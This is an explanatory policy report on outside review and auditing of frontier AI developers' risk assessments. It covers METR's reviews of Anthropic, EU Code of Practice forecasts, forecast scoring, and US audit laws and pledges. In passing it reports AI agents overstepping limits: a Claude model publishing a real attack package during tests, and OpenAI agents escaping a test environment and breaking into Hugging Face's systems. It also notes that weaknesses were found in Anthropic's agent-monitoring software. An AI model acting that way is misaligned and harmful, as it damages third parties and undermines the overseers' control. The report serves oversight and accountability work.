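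METR again published an original and an updated review, but the update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, not changes already made. The two reviews differ very little. In the original, METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have reported 15 reassuring answers and one missing answer. METR removed this significant issue from the update because it expected a correction, and removed a minor complaint because it expected Anthropic to state that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software.

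The updated review no longer objects to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still finds the evidence inadequate. Anthropic could easily correct a sentence, but to meet the main criticism it would have had to run a better survey or provide other evidence, as METR recommended. The policy asks reviewers to list their disagreements, but it does not require Anthropic to answer them or to change a rating.

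By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic's most capable model was the newer Claude Mythos Preview, which the section did not cover. The conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In a separate document in April, Anthropic had described the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models.

### What METR could not verify

In the 2025 pilot, METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one employee. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which is reassuring, but one interview is a weak test of them.

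METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. It also could not publish the company's answers to its list of assumptions. METR acknowledged that it took many of Anthropic's claims on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review.

METR can test a model itself, much as the engineers in the Gujarat pollution experiment took their own measurements, and those tests were some of its best evidence in May. For questions about a company's training methods or what its monitoring has found, METR relies mostly on documents and answers from the company. Anthropic has since pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company, which may help them check such claims.

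Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. All three reviews were checked for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement. As a result, METR rephrased one minor issue in March and changed nothing in May. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It allowed METR to say publicly during the work that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if a review never appeared. There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto. METR still hopes to limit the company's control to redactions, with good reason, since a reviewer may soften a criticism just because the company could block it.

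Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers conducting a full outside review must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. A general veto over what they publish would conflict with these rules.

### SecureBio and the division of expertise

METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes, has published a review of a recent Anthropic risk report. The review describes how an outside assessor can reach a public conclusion about the risk after seeing the unpublished data behind the company's decision and getting answers to follow-up questions.

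Specialist reviewers are particularly useful here because much of the evidence comes from tests with human experts. If three chemists judge that a model's advice would not help much, another chemist can read the same advice and may disagree. A general reviewer can check how many experts took part and what the company asked them, but will struggle to tell whether the experts were right.

Since July, Anthropic has explicitly allowed several reviewers to divide a report, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This makes it easier to match reviewers to subjects, but it may also mean that no single reviewer sees the whole report. Some risks span several sections. For example, better performance in AI research could speed up the development of models that help people make weapons. Someone would have to check that the specialists' conclusions fit together, and the policy does not assign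 that task to any outside reviewer.

Anthropic has not used outside assessment consistently. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no third-party assessment of the unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine a similar version of the model for other dangers.

### From "very low" to "low" in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, a 186-page document covering the period up to July 15. The company raised its rating for sabotage by misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, notes that two of the four threats moved up in severity, though neither went above "low".

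In the weeks before publishing the report, Anthropic discovered that its models had caused security incidents during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 treated its environment as a simulation and published a software package that amounted to a real attack. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on July 23, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

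Outside review did not uncover the incidents either, though it would be unfair to blame METR. It had finished its sabotage review in March, before the earliest incident, and had warned that Anthropic's tests might be missing some misbehaviour. But METR had also found the absence of major incidents since release reassuring. The later discovery suggests that such an absence is less reassuring than it seems, because a company can have an incident without knowing it. A reviewer needs to know how likely the company was to notice an incident before relying on the absence of any.

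The incidents became known after the report's coverage date but before its publication. The policy allows a report to include later information but does not guarantee that it will be complete. The ratings are also hard to interpret because neither term has a probability attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means twice the previous risk or ten times as much.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of help with known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been inactive for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote its February report. A reviewer who accepted the company's description of its safeguards would have repeated the mistake. To find it, someone would have had to check whether the filters were running for every group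 of users, as a financial auditor tests whether staff follow a control.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less sure of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products, and that AI assistance made the company's research significantly faster. Anthropic did not think the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, and concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. A review was therefore not required, regardless of how much Anthropic redacted.

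The Trust could have requested an outside review anyway. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's account published soon afterwards, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not, and thought it should at least ask for one next time. Anthropic's new report needed an outside opinion more than the February one did, because the company had just raised one risk rating, corrected an old one and become less certain of a third. There may still have been good reasons to wait, since reviewing 186 pages properly would take specialists weeks and the Trust had held this power for less than four months.

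The August report also described an unreleased Anthropic model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). All the models in METR's three reviews were in public use before METR finished. If the Trust had asked for a review in August, the reviewers might have been able to comment on the unreleased model before its release.

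## The risk forecasts that AI developers make under the EU Code of Practice

In its risk reports, Anthropic rates the danger of models that already exist. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now. The Code does not require them to have an outside expert review these forecasts.

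### A voluntary code with legal weight

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Code gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

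The Code is not legally binding, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Companies can rely on it until European standards take effect, in August 2027 at the earliest. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and prove its compliance some other way. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A signatory that skipped its forecasts would therefore weaken its evidence that it complies with the Act.

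The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty to forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

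### What Measure 1.1 requires

Each signatory must write a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The framework must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer chooses the tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

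Measure 1.1 then requires the developer to estimate, for every risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. A developer whose models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks, for example, must forecast when one will reach the third. It must justify the estimate and describe the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and a distribution commits the developer to much more. If a developer writes that it expects to cross the next tier in "one to four years" and then crosses it after six months or six years, it could say that it never claimed to be certain. If it instead gives a 10% chance of crossing within one year, 35% within two and 60% within three, it has made three claims that anyone can check later.

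The forecast is a self-set assumption because it can affect what the developer must do next. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. A developer that has forecast a crossing within six months would struggle to argue that it did not foresee it, so it has a reason to forecast a later date. It may also feel pressure to forecast an earlier date, which can impress investors.

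Developers that sign the Code must give their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. The public may see much less, because developers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Under the Code, the AI Office will treat information about future plans as subject to change, so developers are not promising that their forecasts will hold.

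### Tiers without dates

OpenAI and Google have published detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities without giving dates for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the third cyber tier, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The document does not indicate whether OpenAI expects to build such a model next spring or in 2030.

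The summary describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Measure 1.1 requires forecasts only for risks with tiers, so a developer that left out the tiers for a risk would not have to forecast it. OpenAI's full framework may contain both tiers and dates, but only the AI Office could then check the dates against events.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on what it calls alert thresholds. Google sets a threshold below each critical capability level, so that a warning comes if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. This contains a forecast, although Google doesn't express it as a date. In an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months:

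alert threshold = 80 − (5 × 4) = 60

If scores actually rise by 8 points a month, a model that was just below 60 at one test will reach 80 after two and a half months, six weeks before the next test. The threshold gives enough warning only if progress is no faster than assumed. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. It may also update a threshold if it judges that a model triggered the alert while still far from the dangerous level. An outside reviewer could usefully ask what rate of progress Google assumed in each case.

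A dated forecast would fit easily into these documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. It also defines one of its example tiers specifically enough to forecast. A model reaches that tier when it can solve, half of the time, cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. People who disagree about when that will happen could later agree on whether it did, which would be much harder if the threshold were the ability to attack "many" well-defended systems.

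The timelines in companies' safety policies often cover the developer's own plans rather than forecast risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for how often a developer will test its models, which the developer can largely control. Forecasting what those tests will find is harder and more informative.

### Where the Code requires outsiders

The Code gives outside experts several jobs, but reviewing the forecast isn't one of them.

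| Subject | What the developer must obtain or allow |
|---|---|
| Tests during a full risk assessment | Tests by qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| The model after release | Free access for an adequate number of outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed |
| Security | Outside security reviews as appropriate, if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
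| Risk management as a whole | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Forecasts of when a model will cross a tier | Nothing |

The main duty, in Appendix 3.5, is to have outsiders test the model. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

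None of this covers forecasts, because evaluators test existing models, while Measure 1.1 concerns models that may not exist yet. The closest provision is the one on outside assurance, under which an auditor might examine how a developer produces its forecasts. But the developer largely decides when outside assurance is appropriate, and an auditor could approve a careful procedure without checking whether the resulting forecast was plausible.

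Under the Code's text, as reproduced by Future of Life Institute, an independent outsider must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, uses a reviewer that depends entirely on AI developers as its example of an unsuitable one. The Code doesn't specify how much income from a developer amounts to dependence. In June 2026 the AI Office was still seeking advice on evaluators' independence and qualifications, and planned an online workshop for July 15, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

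The AI Office can read the forecasts itself, but in July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code doubted that it had enough people to do this well. They wrote that its staff were busy with urgent deadlines and that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit, which would be well suited to comparing different companies' forecasts.

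AI companies' voluntary safety commitments are incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks, which includes modelling how a capability could lead to harm, was 16%. A company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would have scored 54% overall.

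Stelling and colleagues found that the 12 companies they assessed largely lacked mechanisms for independent oversight, and seven scored zero even on internal audit. They scored written commitments, so a company that has outsiders check its risk models without promising to do so would get no credit. The usefulness of the scores also depends on how well practices from older industries suit AI. Even so, a company that hasn't committed to an internal audit seems unlikely to have committed to an outside check of its forecasts.

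### Pooling companies' forecasts

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. In March 2026, the taskforce heard a presentation from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. One idea was for companies to pool anonymous forecasts twice a year.

The Code already allows something like this, since a signatory may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on July 17, 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes discussions about monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company go further because a competitor has released something unsafe, but it doesn't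 mention forecasts.

Pooling would let a company see that its own forecast was unusual without learning whose forecasts it differed from. The benefit depends on what the pool reports. Suppose five developers give these invented probabilities of crossing the same cyber tier within a year: 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The median is 10% and the average is 20%. Neither figure is the chance that at least one company will cross, which matters most to anyone the model might harm. If the companies' progress were independent, that chance would be:

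1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.40) = 74%

If they all depended on the same breakthroughs, it would be closer to 60%. Either way, a published median of 10% would be badly misleading. The 60% might come from a company with poor judgement or from the one that is furthest ahead. A single expert with high estimates raised the same difficulty in the American earthquake studies of the 1980s. Publishing all five figures without names would be better than publishing an average, although with so few companies, insiders might guess which company gave which figure.

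The companies would also have to forecast the same event. OpenAI and Google define their own levels of danger, so an average of their dates would combine forecasts of different events. The taskforce would need a few common questions, perhaps like those in METR's template. Even then, pooling the forecasts would not replace reviewing them. If every developer has a reason to forecast a late date, the median will be late too, and no one in the pool will have examined the evidence behind any of the forecasts.

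### A developer's 10% and a reviewer's 30%

An outside reviewer who makes a separate forecast provides a stronger check, because both forecasts can be scored. In another invented example, a developer puts the chance that its models will cross a tier within a year at 10%, and a reviewer puts it at 30%. A common measure is the Brier score, which is better when it is lower:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

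The outcome counts as 1 if the model crosses the tier and 0 if it does not.

| | Developer, 10% | Reviewer, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The model crosses the tier | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| The model does not cross it | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The reviewer gets the better score if the model crosses the tier, and otherwise the developer does. But both thought a crossing was unlikely, so neither outcome would refute either forecast. If the true probability were 30%, as the reviewer estimated, the model would still not cross in 70% of cases. A single year's result would therefore usually give the developer the better score, even though the reviewer's estimate was right.

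If both forecasts seemed equally credible at the start, a crossing would raise our confidence in the reviewer's forecast from 50% to 75%, because he gave a crossing three times the probability that the developer did. A year without a crossing would be very weak evidence that the developer was right. It would raise our confidence in the developer's forecast only from 50% to about 56%, because the developer gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the reviewer gave it 70%.

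Over many questions the better forecaster tends to win. If p is the forecast and q the true probability, the average score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster can reduce only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q, so one who wants a good score should report what she believes. With a true probability of 30%, the developer would average 0.25 and the reviewer 0.21. With a true probability of 10%, the developer would average 0.09 and the reviewer 0.13.

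These differences are small, so it takes many results to detect them. Suppose the developer and the reviewer disagreed in the same way on 20 separate questions, and the reviewer was right each time that the probability was 30%. The developer would still have the better total score about 11% of the time and would tie about 13% of the time. A company that makes one forecast a year for each of the Code's four main risks would need five years to produce 20 results. Those results also wouldn't be independent, because one advance in reasoning could push a model over several tiers at once.

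Before forecasting when a model will solve half of a set of eight-hour cyber challenges, the developer and the reviewer could forecast when one will solve half of the two-hour and four-hour challenges. They could check those forecasts sooner, some perhaps within months. But someone who predicts test scores well may still misjudge when a model becomes dangerous. Similarly, the actuaries who corrected Anthem's calculations in California then gave a range for claims growth that soon proved too low.

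### A review before the forecast takes effect

A pre-release review of a forecast would end before the developer approves the framework containing that forecast. The following example uses the same invented developer and reviewer to show how such a review could work.

1. The developer turns each forecast into a question with dates. It gives the probability that a model will cross the tier within 6, 12 and 24 months, and specifies which test results would count as crossing.
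2. It gives the reviewer its evidence, including the test results of successive models, its plans for computing power and new training methods, and any incidents. It lists what it has held back and why.
3. The reviewer makes his own forecast before he sees the developer's, and lodges it with the AI Office. If he saw the 10% first, he might end at 15% when the evidence alone would have led him to 30%.
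4. The two exchange forecasts and reasons. The developer replies in writing to each point of disagreement and either changes its figure or explains why it hasn't.
5. The developer publishes both forecasts, the main reasons, its reply and any figure it has changed. The AI Office receives the full text.
6. When each date arrives, someone other than the developer decides whether a model has crossed the tier, and the AI Office publishes the scores.

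The second step would require some information that developers already have to prepare. Under the Code, a report on each model must describe the methods and resources the developer intends to use to develop it further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ. The reviewer would need this information earlier and in more detail.

The last step matters because developers currently decide for themselves which tier a model has reached. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but such declarations are a poor basis for scoring forecasts, because they would count as crossings even if the model lacked the capability. A less cautious company could avoid having its forecast marked wrong by declaring nothing. One solution is to ask for separate forecasts of whether the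 developer will declare a crossing and whether outside tests will show one.

A company can also change the outcome by delaying a model because its reviewer was worried. The model then does not reach the tier, and the reviewer gets the worse score even though the warning worked. This would give reviewers who care about their scores a reason to want their warnings ignored. Forecasts should therefore state their assumptions, for example that training goes ahead as planned. If the plan changes, the AI Office should record the question as void and say why.

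The record of scores would help in setting the safety margin that the existing Code requires a developer to include when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose models had repeatedly crossed tiers earlier than it forecast would need a wider margin. At present, it can be difficult for anyone outside the company and the AI Office to check such a history.

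### What the disagreement would change

This procedure would not force the developer to accept 30%. In some cases the difference would not matter. Suppose that preparing early for the next tier, by improving security and safeguards, costs €20 million. If the developer is unprepared when a model crosses, it will lose €100 million from a delayed release. It should prepare early if the probability of crossing is above:

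€20 million ÷ €100 million = 20%

The disagreement changes the decision, because the developer would wait at 10% and start work now at 30%. But this calculation includes only the developer's own losses. If being unprepared would also cause €900 million of expected harm to other people, the threshold falls to 2%, and both forecasts support preparing now. A reviewer might then help more by questioning why the developer left out those losses than by arguing over the forecasts.

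METR's template shows why the timing matters. Before a developer builds a model that reaches the template's example cyber tier, it must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. A company that needs nine months to install such security therefore has to start before a test shows that the model is dangerous.

### Loss data, secrecy and speed

A reviewer can compare an insurer's estimates with what claims eventually cost. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a reviewer can't check their estimates of harm the same way. Forecasts of when a model will cross a risk tier avoid part of this problem, because test results can show whether a forecast was right even if no one is hurt.

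A forecast of when a model will cross a risk tier leaves out how likely the model is to cause harm once it does. Suppose a developer puts the chance of crossing a tier at 10% and a reviewer puts it at 30%. On the reviewer's figure, the combined risk of catastrophe is 0.03% if a model that crosses the tier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and 0.3% if that chance is 1 in 100. Uncertainty about the harm can therefore matter more than the disagreement between the developer and the reviewer. A forecaster's good score for predicting capabilities is not a reason to trust their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

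Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. To forecast well, the reviewer would need to know what the developer plans to train and when, which is information that competitors also want. The Code already expects outside evaluators to protect confidential information and have adequate security, and a reviewer could accept the same terms. Publishing probabilities would reveal less than publishing plans, but if a probability jumped from 10% to 60% in six months, competitors would still learn that something had changed.

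The developer could delay publication, provided that the AI Office saw both forecasts immediately and the delay had a limit. When outside evaluators test a model after release, the Code generally forbids the developer to delay publication of their results by more than 30 business days. A similar limit would suit forecasts. Without one, a company might hide an embarrassing disagreement until the year was over and the forecast was of little use.

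The speed of releases makes it difficult to review each model separately. A developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests of a model. If a forecast review took as long, it would fill the four weeks and leave no time for a written reply.

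Reviewing forecasts on a fixed schedule would be easier. The Code already requires a developer to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year. A review every six months would better suit the pace of the field and would match the proposed pooling of forecasts. The developer could then release several models under the same reviewed forecast, but would have to call the reviewer back if a model crossed a tier or the developer's own estimate rose sharply.

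When reviews follow a fixed schedule, a forecast can go out of date within weeks of the last one. The developer will usually notice first, but it may prefer to overlook the problem. The reviewer should therefore receive new test results between reviews and be able to reopen the question on their own initiative. That would take more of the reviewer's time, and the experts who could do this work are often the same people developers need to test their models.

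## Laws, pledges and proposals on who reviews AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice lets AI developers forecast their own risks without outside review. In the United States, Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 on auditing AI developers, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under most of these arrangements, reviewers check whether a developer follows its own procedures, not whether its risk estimates are right.

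A developer can follow good procedures and still misjudge the risk. Suppose its monitoring software catches 95% of harmful actions by AI agents in tests, and it rates the risk of sabotage as low. An auditor can confirm that the software runs on every system and that staff respond to its alerts. But whether the risk is low depends on how often the agents try something harmful and how much damage they could do. At the rate measured in tests, the software would miss about one attempt every ten years if the agents try twice a year, and 50 attempts a year if they try 1,000 times.

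Checking procedures is still worthwhile. It could have revealed that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can't be the reviewer | When the review happens | If the reviewer is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A firm with a financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Every year from 2028 | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state may sue over violations |
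| California SB 813 | Anyone who wants a review | The state must publish criteria by 2028 | No set time | No required response |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | People with ties likely to impair their judgement | Depends on the audit | The company receives the report |
| White House accord | The company | Not defined | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 | A board committee sees that the company fixes problems |
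| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Continuously at Anthropic | Not settled |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois also requires annual independent audits, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

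Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the Act. Because developers write the frameworks themselves, the auditor mostly measures a company against its own promises. A promise to test models "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test them every month. Breaking a promise can lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer may well recommend the vaguer wording.

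An auditor might still have to examine the risk estimate itself. The same part of the Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor has to look at the evidence for a rating of "very low" to decide whether it was reasonable.

Another provision lets developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if it requires outside audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. This suggests that legislators thought the Illinois audit covered risk assessments. But it gives an auditor little basis for challenging a developer's estimate, and the auditor would judge only whether the estimate was reasonable. As with American pension plans, the developer could still choose an optimistic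 one.

The developer selects and pays the auditor but can't tie the fee to the result. The Act doesn't exclude former employees or limit how long an auditor may serve. Unlike a Canadian insurer, a developer that replaces its auditor doesn't have to explain why. The rule on financial interests covers only those between the auditor and the developer under review, so an audit firm with shares in a competitor could take the job and might profit from a harsh report.

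Auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish it with redactions and send the redacted version to the state. An Illinois official might therefore read that the auditor found a serious departure from the framework without being able to see what it was. Canada's insurance supervisor, by contrast, receives its peer reviewers' full reports in confidence.

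The audit isn't tied to the release of new models. If a developer releases a model in February 2028 and the auditor reports in December, people will have used the model for ten months by then. The developer does not have to withdraw the model or change its estimate after a critical report. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

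### California's rules for auditors

SB 813, which became law in California on September 9, 2026, sets rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. These organisations should be able to judge a developer's estimates as well as its procedures. Each must report annually to the state on its methods and any changes in its funding, but need not report what it found at the companies.

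The law may encourage audits by treating them as evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI systems. The fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. A developer might pay for an audit to help its defence, though the other side could presumably use a critical report against it.

An earlier version of the bill would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in July that the bill had failed, but legislators passed the version without the shield at the end of August. Another draft, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance.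 The final law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A companion law, AB 1405, uses the same definition, so its auditors will mainly judge procedures. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out these audits from January 1, 2029. They may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

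AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, they can apply the day after they finish, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Licensed accountants meet most of these requirements by following their profession's existing standards, which should help accounting firms enter the field quickly. These firms have long experience testing whether staff follow a procedure, but much less judging whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. If they do most of the audits, the audits may focus even more on checking paperwork.

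Illinois requires an audit but sets few rules about the auditor. It could fill part of that gap by requiring auditors to meet California's tests of independence. California has detailed rules for auditors, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, though it creates no new regulatory requirements.

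Each company promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company therefore decides what its controls are intended to do. If it wrongly believes that its models are nearly harmless, its controls may be weak and still operate as intended.

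The companies met administration officials on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also promised that by January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls and would aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. An auditor may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. If a company asks its auditor to help write them, the auditor will later be checking its own work.

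In December, the White House described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety". That phrase is broader than the accord's wording and might include the company's risk estimates, but it is unclear whether the companies understood it that way. The accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. A federal task force announced on October 4 had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which made the report due at the beginning of February 2027.

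### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who can use a developer's internal systems, read its documents and question its staff much as an employee could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two assessments done before these pledges.

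In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

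Evidence of this sort can change a risk rating, although neither assessment reviewed one. If the monitoring software in the earlier example catches 70% of harmful actions instead of 95%, it misses six times as many as the developer assumed. A reviewer who sees only the developer's written report is unlikely to discover that.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what limits it places on what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as their developers intend. The last question includes whether current training methods are likely to keep working on more capable models. To answer that, evaluators would have to make their own forecast, which goes well beyond checking procedures.

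They also propose that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not criticism it disliked, and evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, the company could have vetoed publication.

A senior employee of the developer would have to consider each recommendation, and the company would then publish which ones it intended to adopt and how. Any serious concern that remained unresolved would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for cases in which the company's governance had failed. Until then, a board that disagreed with the evaluators could overrule them, although the disagreement would become public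 in the quarterly report.

Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may begin to think like its staff, much as an earthquake review panel can become less independent after years of workshops. Quarterly reports would help outsiders notice if their criticism became milder. It would also help if someone from another organisation read the reports and questioned the conclusions. The pledges leave open who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and how long they stay.

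### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would verify a developer's safety claims as well as its compliance with rules. A developer's statement that a risk is low is a safety claim, so the auditors would have to examine that estimate. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

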